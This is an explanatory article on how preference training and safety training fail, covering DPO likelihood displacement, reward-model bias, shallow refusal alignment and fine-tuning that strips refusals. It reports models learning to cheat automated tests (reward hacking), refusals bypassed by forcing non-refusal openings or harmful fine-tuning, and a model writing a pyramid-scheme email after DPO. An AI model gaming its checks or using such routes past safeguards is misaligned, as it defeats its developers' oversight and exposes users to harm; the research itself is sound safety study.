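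Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With a weak penalty, most runs performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a simple quadratic fitted them about equally well. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation, so length cannot have been the only feature involved.

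DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), is high for any answer that training has made more likely. Each comparison constrains only the difference in reward between two answers. The data cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and many models can fit the data equally well.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the starting model gives the first two equal probability. Two raters disagree about which of those two is better, and nobody has rated the third. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two remain equally likely, so a model that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the unrated answer 98%. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model would at least have to score the third answer before training could favour it, but DPO has no such step.

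The developer's usual measurements did not show the decline either. Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size and found no clear relationship between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs and how good the summaries were. NSF, ONR, the US Air Force, charities and the engineering company Bosch supported the work. However, the acknowledgements link all of this money to laboratories in Massachusetts and Texas, while three of the five lead authors were at Stanford.

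### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee useful training. Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to give answers that score better than its other answers. If a reward model gives a good answer 8.01 and a poor one 8.00, it ranks them correctly but provides almost no training signal.

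How fast a language model can improve depends on reward variance, the spread of scores among the answers it is likely to give. The Princeton group showed that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying every score by a constant did not help in their early tests, probably because it also amplifies the noise in training.

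They tested the theory on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a large reward model to supply the true reward. They created a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. Five other reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly, but had about three to six times the variance. True reward rose much more slowly when training used the perfectly accurate model than when it used the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models even worked better than training on the true reward.

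That advantage is temporary. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Because accuracy limits over-optimisation while variance determines the speed of training, an average of the two predicted early improvement better than either alone (a correlation of 0.94). Variance also depends on which answers a language model tends to give, so a reward model that suits one language model can be a poor choice for another, which can't be seen from a ranking by accuracy alone. NSF and ONR helped fund the research, as did OpenAI and several philanthropies.

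### Length bias in current reward models

Length bias persists, but it no longer always favours long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, including the top model in a prominent accuracy ranking. For each school mathematics question, they paired a wrong answer first with a correct answer of about 170 words, then with the same correct answer padded to about 480 words. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases.

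All five models showed a significant difference. An older model scored the padded answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes by so much that a short wrong answer beat a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had selected their training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected. However, padded arithmetic is an artificial test and does not show how these models score long answers that contain useful detail. The Stanford group also found that all five scored confident wrong answers above hedged ones and rewarded some agreement with users' mistakes.

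Language models that act as judges vary in the same way. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured padded answers, while a Claude model slightly penalised them. All of the judges detected when a shortened answer was incomplete, so they were not judging by length alone.

Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to length and removing it. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. But removing one bias may strengthen another. In the worked example, subtracting 0.01 points per word would put A back ahead of B, but if the reward model also gave extra points for confident wording, training would then push harder toward it.

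In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of a length penalty on an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. The penalty shortened the model's answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice results did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage. Without the penalty, the same training caused neither problem.

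The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. Their standard is demanding because it requires testing the answers a model gives after training and measuring several biases at once. Their own experiment supports it, because a fixed set of old answers could not have revealed the new overconfidence. Many evaluators now correct for length when they rank chatbots, but that does not detect a bias that has moved elsewhere. The acknowledgements in *One Bias After Another* list charitable and Stanford funding but no federal agency.

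### Rubrics and automatic checkers

AI judges that follow a written rubric and programs that check answers can also reward the wrong thing. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), biases towards particular wording and self-praise produced the familiar pattern in which, after a certain point in training, the biased score kept rising while an unbiased score stalled or fell. The affected models got worse at the tasks they had trained on, but some declined very little on Arena-Hard, a general chatbot test.

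Programs that check a model's work are less easily swayed by flattery, but they may test only part of what the developer wants. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes a task in which a model earns its reward by passing tests, while the researchers separately check whether its mathematics is right. The team, mainly at the University of Michigan, found that open-weight models could learn to cheat before reinforcement learning began, even when only 1% of the SFT examples showed cheating. The behaviour resurfaced once the models trained against the tests. The examples came from another model's output, a common source of training data, so one model's reward hacking can pass to the next through data that nobody has checked closely.

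## Preference training that lowers the probability of the preferred answer

Developers use DPO to make preferred answers more likely, but in many training runs those answers become less likely, even though the loss falls steadily. Razin and colleagues at Princeton showed that this effect, called likelihood displacement, can undo a model's refusals even when the training is meant only to teach refusal.

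### What the DPO loss measures

The DPO loss comes from putting DPO's implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. In the derivation given by *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the full reward also has a term that depends only on the prompt, but this is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. The loss for one pair is then:

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x)) − log(π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

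As before, x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model under training and π₀ the starting model. The first logarithm is the gap between the two answers in the current model. The second is the same gap in the starting model, which is fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by widening the first gap. Raising the probability of y⁺ does this, but so does lowering the probability of both answers, as long as that of y⁻ falls by a larger factor. The loss does not depend on which other answers gain the lost probability, because they do not appear in the formula.

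Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, and a rater prefers "No" to "Never". The table shows two possible results of training with β = 0.1.

| | Starting model | Bad result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" (not in the pair) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.567 | 0.567 |

At the start the two gaps are equal, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. In the bad result, "No" goes from twice as likely as "Never" to 30 times as likely, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × log 15) = 0.567. But the model now usually answers "Yes", the opposite of what the rater preferred. The good result has the same loss, because "No" is also 30 times as likely as "Never" there, so a developer who watched only the loss could not tell the two results apart.

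Likelihood displacement occurs when preferred answers become less probable even as preference training reduces its loss. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, as when probability shifts from "No" to "No, I wouldn't". They call it catastrophic if the answers that gain probability are much worse, and only this form is a failure of alignment training.

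### Training on a single prompt

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to small models, to interference between many examples or many words, or to the SFT that usually comes before DPO. The Princeton group tested a case with almost none of these complications. They showed a model a statement and asked whether it would say such a thing. They then used DPO to train it on that one prompt for 100 steps, with one preferred word and one rejected word. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of words and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step.

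| Model | Preferred, rejected | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Words with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

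Words opposite or unrelated in meaning to the preferred word gained probability only when the preferred and rejected words were similar. Displacement also occurred in models trained without SFT and in a model with 8 billion parameters, so none of the earlier explanations can fully account for it.

These figures overstate the lasting drop, because each is the largest fall between any two points in a run, averaged over the runs, rather than the change from start to end. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 by step 5, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front of it. By step 100, the preferred word was more likely than at the start in four of the six rows, and in the other two, different spellings of it had taken over. The opposite answers were therefore temporary, but they could still matter in practice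 because developers often make only one pass through their preference data.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The group's refusal experiment is stronger evidence, because the damage was still there when training ended. The group used two models that already had some safety training, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. The group then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

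On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Developers sometimes accept fewer refusals in exchange for a more helpful model, but this training was not designed to preserve helpfulness. In one case, Llama twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After DPO trained it to prefer one of these refusals to the other, it wrote the email.

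The preference pairs caused the drop in refusals. The models already refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal and can also lower that of the other, just as lowering the probability of "Never" also lowered that of "No". Choosing at random between answers of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings were not the cause. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced refusals.

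Developers often build preference data from a model's own answers, so the set-up is realistic. However, the group used the highest learning rate they tested that still reduced the loss, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

### Why similar answers cause it

A language model represents the prompt and the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers, called its unembedding. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results (the inner product). It then converts the scores into probabilities. When each answer is a single token, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

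Suppose the lists have just two entries, with "No" as (−2, 1), "Never" as (−3, 0) and "Yes" as (2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1). Moving the hidden embedding by 0.6 times this difference changes the score of "No" by −0.6, "Never" by −1.8 and "Yes" by +1.8. If their probabilities began at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, they become about 0.33, 0.05 and 0.61. "Yes" gains because "Never" is more strongly negative in meaning than "No", so moving from "Never" towards "No" also moves towards "Yes".

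Training also adjusts the words' own lists, which pushes "No" up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues proved that if the hidden embedding could not move, the preferred word would never lose probability in this one-prompt case. Ren and Sutherland at the University of British Columbia had analysed a model with a fixed hidden embedding and proposed that pushing down a rejected answer squeezes probability towards whatever is already most likely. Given the proof, that squeeze can't account for displacement alone, though it may contribute.

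Longer answers have a hidden embedding before every token. The group's analysis led them to a measure of similarity between two answers, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings for the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the sum for the rejected one. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, and ‖H⁺‖² is the inner product of H⁺ with itself. The score is zero if the two sums are identical and −‖H⁺‖² if their inner product is zero. A higher score predicts more displacement.

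The formula needed testing because it simplifies the theory: it gives every pair of embeddings the same positive weight, although close to a third of the true weights were negative. The group ranked the answer pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. The preferred answers lost more probability as the score rose, and they gained probability at the lowest scores. Two other measures, one of which counted the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

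The score has its own length bias, because it tends to be high when the rejected answer is the longer one. The group therefore replaced the sums with averages for the refusal data.

### Remedies

The group compared three ways to prevent the loss of refusals. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, whose answers are the most distinct. The second kept all the pairs and added an SFT term, −λ · log π(y⁺|x), to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the term. The loss then depends on the preferred answer's own probability as well as the gap. Meta added a similar term when it trained Llama 3. The third used answers that people had labelled and always paired a refusal with a non-refusal.

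| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred answers (Gemma, Llama) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −59.2, −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2, +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6, +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the most distinct 5% | −45.7, −27.7 | Rose, and by more than with the SFT term |

Filtering raised refusal rates even though the preferred answers still became less likely. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, so filtering seems to have made the displacement harmless without stopping it. A developer who tracks the probability of preferred answers would therefore get a false alarm, and would need to read or test what the model writes.

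Filtering also discarded most of the data. It kept only about 18 of roughly 370 pairs, and refusals fell again once the group kept more than 15%. A company that pays for its comparisons would waste less data by using an SFT term. Human-labelled pairs also look promising, but the group trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate, which may explain part of the result.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement is common. Many developers have used DPO successfully, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or outperformed existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning. Razin and colleagues' theory describes how probabilities change at one moment in training, not over a whole run, and it treats hidden embeddings as free to move without modelling the network that produces them. For longer answers, the theory can help to predict when the preferred answer will lose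 probability, but not whether a good or a bad answer will gain it.

Later research has mostly refined the explanation and proposed more remedies. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments in which training on one pair also changed the probability of similar answers in other pairs. Razin's group had shown mathematically that this could happen even when the pairs do not contradict each other. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance, chosen to resist displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps pairs whose two answers are hard to tell apart, but uses them only to suggest the direction in which to update the model.

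It is unclear how much a developer gains from changing the loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the preferred answers lost little probability in DPO with an added SFT term, but it includes no run without the term for comparison. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Wrong rankings that training leaves in place

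DPO can also leave the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), based mainly at New York University, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the open-weight models they tested after RLHF or DPO scored below 60%. On one dataset, four such models scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after correcting for length. Perfect training on perfect data would typically have given them more than 90%.

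To see why, the group trained three models with DPO and followed individual pairs. In the run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. The loss fell mainly because training widened the gap between the two answers in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

The DPO loss measures change from the starting model, so a pair that the starting model ranks wrongly can be hard to correct. Let c = log(π₀(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)), which is positive when the starting model favours the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues proved that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on that pair is no higher than −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1, if the rejected answer starts out twice as likely as the preferred one, the loss must fall from its initial 0.693 to 0.659, which is easy. But small differences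 add up over long answers. If both answers have 200 tokens and the preferred answer's tokens are on average 22% less likely than the rejected answer's, c is about 50 and the loss must fall to 0.007.

This ranking failure and displacement can each occur without the other. In the bad result of the "No" and "Never" example, the model ranks the pair correctly before and after training, yet it usually answers "Yes". If the preferred answer's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while the rejected answer's falls from 0.40 to 0.30, there is no displacement, but the model still ranks the pair incorrectly.

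A wrong ranking is also less clearly harmful. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, partly because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose with the share of the model's answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, rankings kept improving while the answers got worse. The training experiments used only one dataset. NSF, ONR and the National Institutes of Health helped fund the research, as did Samsung, Apple and Google.

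### A similar effect in reinforcement learning

Displacement also occurs outside DPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes answers that score above the group's average reward more likely and those below it less likely. If two of eight answers are right, every token in the right answers gets a weight of +1.73, and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.58, even those in correct steps.

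GRPO penalises every part of a wrong answer equally, which can keep right answers from becoming more probable. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied a single GRPO update to each of a set of mathematics questions. For some questions, the right answers barely gained probability or even lost it, an effect they call lazy likelihood displacement. The worst affected questions tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. For instance, when asked how many odd primes are below 30, one model reasoned well but left out 29 and answered eight instead of nine. GRPO then penalised all the good steps along with the mistake.

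Ignoring the wrong answers usually let the right ones gain more probability, but it lowered the average score on five mathematics tests from 41.1% to 39.8%. Removing the penalty only from tokens that resembled the right answers instead raised average scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points across models of up to 3 billion parameters. The smallest gain is weak evidence, since most of it came from one extra correct answer on a 30-question test. The funders included Canadian public research agencies and a South Korean ministry. *ANCORA* (2026) adds that small groups of sampled answers make the problem worse, because the whole penalty falls on the few wrong answers the model happened to write.

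The effect can make training collapse. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. At first the reward rose while the probability of right answers stayed flat. From about step 60 that probability fell slowly, but the reward kept rising. After about step 120 the probability dropped sharply and training collapsed. Many wrong answers had begun with a good search, so the training method, GRPO, penalised the same first step that the right answers needed. The researchers, who included one from Meta, added a penalty that applies only when an answer's probability falls, and only to the tokens responsible. The penalty kept training stable and improved average results by 37% to 45% relative to ordinary GRPO.

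Both GRPO experiments measured whether answers were correct, so they do not show that the method weakens refusals.

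## Refusal training that changes only the first few words

Alignment training can raise a model's refusal rate, as intended, and still leave most of its behaviour unchanged. In shallow safety alignment, the training mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few words of its answer. The model opens with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. If the answer starts some other way, the training does little to stop the model from completing a harmful answer.

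Qi and colleagues, who named the problem in 2024, explained it by splitting the probability of a harmful answer into two parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful start) × P(harmful rest, given a harmful start)

Suppose a base model has a 0.7 chance of starting a harmful answer and a 0.9 chance of continuing it once started, so the chance of a complete harmful answer is 0.63. Training that lowers only the first chance, to 0.001, reduces the total to 0.0009. Training that also lowers the second chance to 0.05 reduces the total to 0.00005. A safety test with a few hundred requests would probably find no harmful answers from either model, so it could not distinguish shallow training from deep training.

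### Evidence from Llama 2 and Gemma

The group tested models on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted towards the harmful-answer rate. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

The researchers also tested the base versions, which had no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. Gemma's rate dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Full instructions rarely follow such an apology in ordinary text, and a model learns that pattern in pretraining. Alignment training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to start with an apology.

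To see whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models token by token on 330 harmful answers. The KL divergence between their predictions was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next word much as the base model does. The difference also fades in ordinary answers, but this matters more for refusals because the unchanged part includes the harmful content. Several known ways of getting past a model's refusals depend on this weakness, since they all work by keeping the answer from starting with a refusal.

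### Why the training stops at the opening

People who write example answers for SFT don't naturally start explaining how to make a weapon and then stop to refuse, so the examples never show a recovery from a bad start. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so there is almost no chance to penalise what would come next.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), a study based mainly at the University of Southampton, Lyu, Cai and colleagues add that the base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun. SFT raises the score of each word in an example by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the base model gives the opening word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a later word 0.95, the values of 1 − p are 0.98 and 0.05, so SFT raises the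 later word's score by about a twentieth as much. The group proved that when a base model is nearly certain of the later words, both SFT and DPO initially barely change their probabilities.

Real models meet this condition only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next word in a refusal rose steeply after the first few positions, but to about 0.5 rather than close to 1, so the later words still receive some training. The same rise occurred in harmful answers, which helps explain why a model tends to finish whichever kind of answer it has started.

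*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a more general explanation, in which early words get a stronger training signal because every later prediction depends on them. If either explanation is right, training on more refusals of the usual kind would do little to change the later words.

### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Many businesses fine-tune a finished model on their own examples, such as customer emails or product descriptions. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. They trained two models for one pass through public datasets of instructions and answers, then measured how often the models gave harmful answers.

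| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% to 16.1% | 5.5% to 31.8% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% to 12.1% | 4.5% to 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% to 18.8% | Not tested |

For Llama, the group used the officially recommended settings, and more aggressive training generally did more damage. OpenAI let customers choose only the number of passes through the data, so they could not train GPT-3.5 Turbo less aggressively. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. Adding refusal examples to the Alpaca data only partly reduced the damage. With 500 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7%, still well above its rate before the training, and 1,000 examples did no better.

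A developer who tests only the new task would not notice any of this. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that their models have become less safe.

The 2024 experiments linked this damage to shallow alignment. Training on summaries of dialogues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-answer rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. Database queries raised it to 15.4%, and school mathematics to only 3.3%. For summaries and queries, most of the increase came in the first 10 of more than 600 updates, by which point the rates had reached 22.1% and 13.6%.

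Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the model begins its ordinary answers. Alignment training had made it very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the new examples began directly with the summary or the query. This mismatch caused large changes in the probabilities of the first few words, where refusals also occur. The timing fits this explanation, but the group offers it as a hypothesis.

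### Why Gemma barely changed

The same training raised Gemma's harmful-answer rate only slightly, from 1.8% to 2.0% after summaries, 2.8% after database queries and 2.9% after mathematics. This seems to conflict with the explanation, because Gemma's safety training was also shallow, judging by its stock openings and the KL divergence.

However, the group trained Gemma with a quarter of Llama's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so the results do not show that Gemma is the more robust model. Another test suggests that the size of the early updates matters a great deal. When the group raised Llama's learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates, a common precaution called warm-up, the harmful-answer rate was 3.8% instead of 23.4% after summary training, and 3.3% instead of 15.4% after database-query training. The model learned both tasks just as well with warm-up.

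Gemma had no deeper safeguards either, since training on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised its rate to 81.6%, close to Llama's 88.9%. Shallow alignment is therefore best understood as a weakness that aggressive training exposes. Harmless fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a model's refusals, and a developer who trains gently may lose few of them.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) supports this view with experiments on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, in which better training settings cut a harmful-answer rate from 16% to below 5%. Chen, Shen and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) that some conflict between safety and new abilities is unavoidable. The warm-up results suggest that this conflict is not large on simple tasks such as summaries and queries, though it may be larger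 on others.

### Two remedies and their costs

Qi and colleagues tried to extend refusal training beyond the first few words by adding examples it normally lacks. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model learned to refuse immediately, as usual. In the other half, the text began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal, to teach the model to stop even after it has begun a harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary requests with Llama's original answers to keep its other behaviour the same.

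After this recovery training, the aligned model differed from the base model much further into a harmful answer. When an answer had already begun harmfully, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained model in 3% to 5%. The retrained model also resisted two other kinds of attack better, although one still succeeded on 18% of requests. General quality fell slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. Meta had not released its alignment data, so the group could only add the new examples to a finished model and could not test them as part of the original training.

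The other remedy protects the first few words during later fine-tuning. It replaces the usual SFT loss for each token with:

−(2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log(π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)))

Here yₜ is the token at position t in the example answer. The model being trained gives it probability π(yₜ), and the aligned model, before any fine-tuning, gave it π₀(yₜ). βₜ sets how strongly the loss limits change at that position. The loss multiplies each token's ordinary SFT gradient by 2 / (1 + (π/π₀)^βₜ). At the start π equals π₀, so the multiplier is 1, as in SFT. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, the multiplier is 0.02 if βₜ is 2, but 0.89 if βₜ is 0.1. The group used high values for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could learn a new task while the openings of its answers stayed nearly fixed.

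The table gives Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-answer rate after fine-tuning on four kinds of data.

| Method | Summaries | Database queries | Mathematics | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary SFT with warm-up | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 89.4% |
| Protective loss | 23.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 29.1% |
| Protective loss with warm-up | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
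| Recovery training, then ordinary SFT | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.9% | 55.2% |

The group's main comparison is between the protective loss with warm-up and ordinary SFT without warm-up, so it overstates how much the loss helped with harmless data. Warm-up alone produced nearly all of the improvement on summaries and queries. On summaries, the loss without warm-up produced almost no improvement, probably because the first few updates did their damage before the protection took effect. With harmful examples, however, the improvement came from the loss, and warm-up alone did not help.

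With protection, Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%, while Gemma's did not fall. Strong protection for every token held the rate after harmful examples to 0.5%, but mathematical accuracy fell to 2.1%. The loss function also works only if the person running the fine-tuning uses it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose it, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. The effects of recovery training stay with the model, but as the last row shows, they give limited protection against someone who sets out to remove the refusals.

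### Newer open-weight models

The exact figures for Llama 2, released in 2023, are dated, but the weakness persists in later models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. Llama's harmful-answer rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra refusal training beforehand brought both rates to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples then raised them to between 60% and 86%.

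The training used a higher learning rate than the 2024 experiments on Llama 2. Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so a developer would probably have noticed a problem. Qwen's loss of refusals is more worrying because its score on the same test fell by less than five points. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters, Llama's harmful-answer rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

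The refusals were as easy to restore as to remove. After the 100-example training, ten refusal examples returned the models' rate to zero. Even without further training, starting one damaged Llama model's answers with an apology cut its rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, much as it had with the base version of Llama 2. In another damaged version, however, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%. Guo and colleagues also decoded the model's internal activity layer by layer. Signs of a refusal still built up inside the fine-tuned Llama, but signs of compliance built up earlier and ended higher. These results suggest that fine-tuning had overridden the refusals without erasing them. The work was supported by an NSF grant to a centre for confidential computing, which protects data while computers process it.

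Researchers still disagree about why harmless training has this effect. One popular explanation is that a few unusual examples conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues chose examples that conflicted with it as little as possible, and the rates still exceeded 50%. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that updates which at first leave safety alone can shift towards the parameters that safety depends on as training continues. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible causes, including similarity between the new data and the safety data, and a tendency to revert towards what the model learned in pretraining. Several of these explanations could be true alongside shallow alignment, which mainly explains why so little has to change before refusals disappear.

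The effect of safety training may also be concentrated in a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study in which 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the effect, and another that traced it in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another.

### Protection beyond the first words

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that attackers have found a way around defences that act only on the first words of an answer. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can turn to harmful content even when well into a refusal. They recommend training models to recover at any point in an answer, which extends the recovery examples of 2024.

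In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead protect particular words wherever they occur. They compared an aligned Qwen model with its base version to find the words whose probability safety training raises most, such as "cannot", "but" and "I". Making 50 of these words more likely cut the base model's harmful-answer rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while making random words more likely had no such effect. Their fine-tuning method keeps the probabilities of such words close to the aligned model's. In tests on four models, with up to 10% harmful examples in the training data, it kept accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, but the models still gave harmful answers 6% to 9% of the time on one benchmark and 14% to 30% on another.

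In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Davis, and Microsoft Research make use of this shallowness. If the opening determines the rest of the answer, a developer can train the model to begin with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. They tested this on conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. The share of safe responses rose from 60% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46% to 93% for Qwen3-8B. But the models also refused many more harmless requests. On one demanding test, these refusals rose from 30% to 54% for Llama and from 16% to 57% for Qwen. The researchers call this drawback modest, which is hard to accept for a general assistant that would refuse more than half of the harmless requests in such a test.

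### Reasoning models

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the first words they generate come before the answer the user reads. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point at which four open-weight reasoning models settle on a refusal. They gave the models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, generated five chains of reasoning for each, and then sampled five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers that shared only the request. The reasoning therefore affects whether the model refuses, and the decision is not always settled before the reasoning starts.

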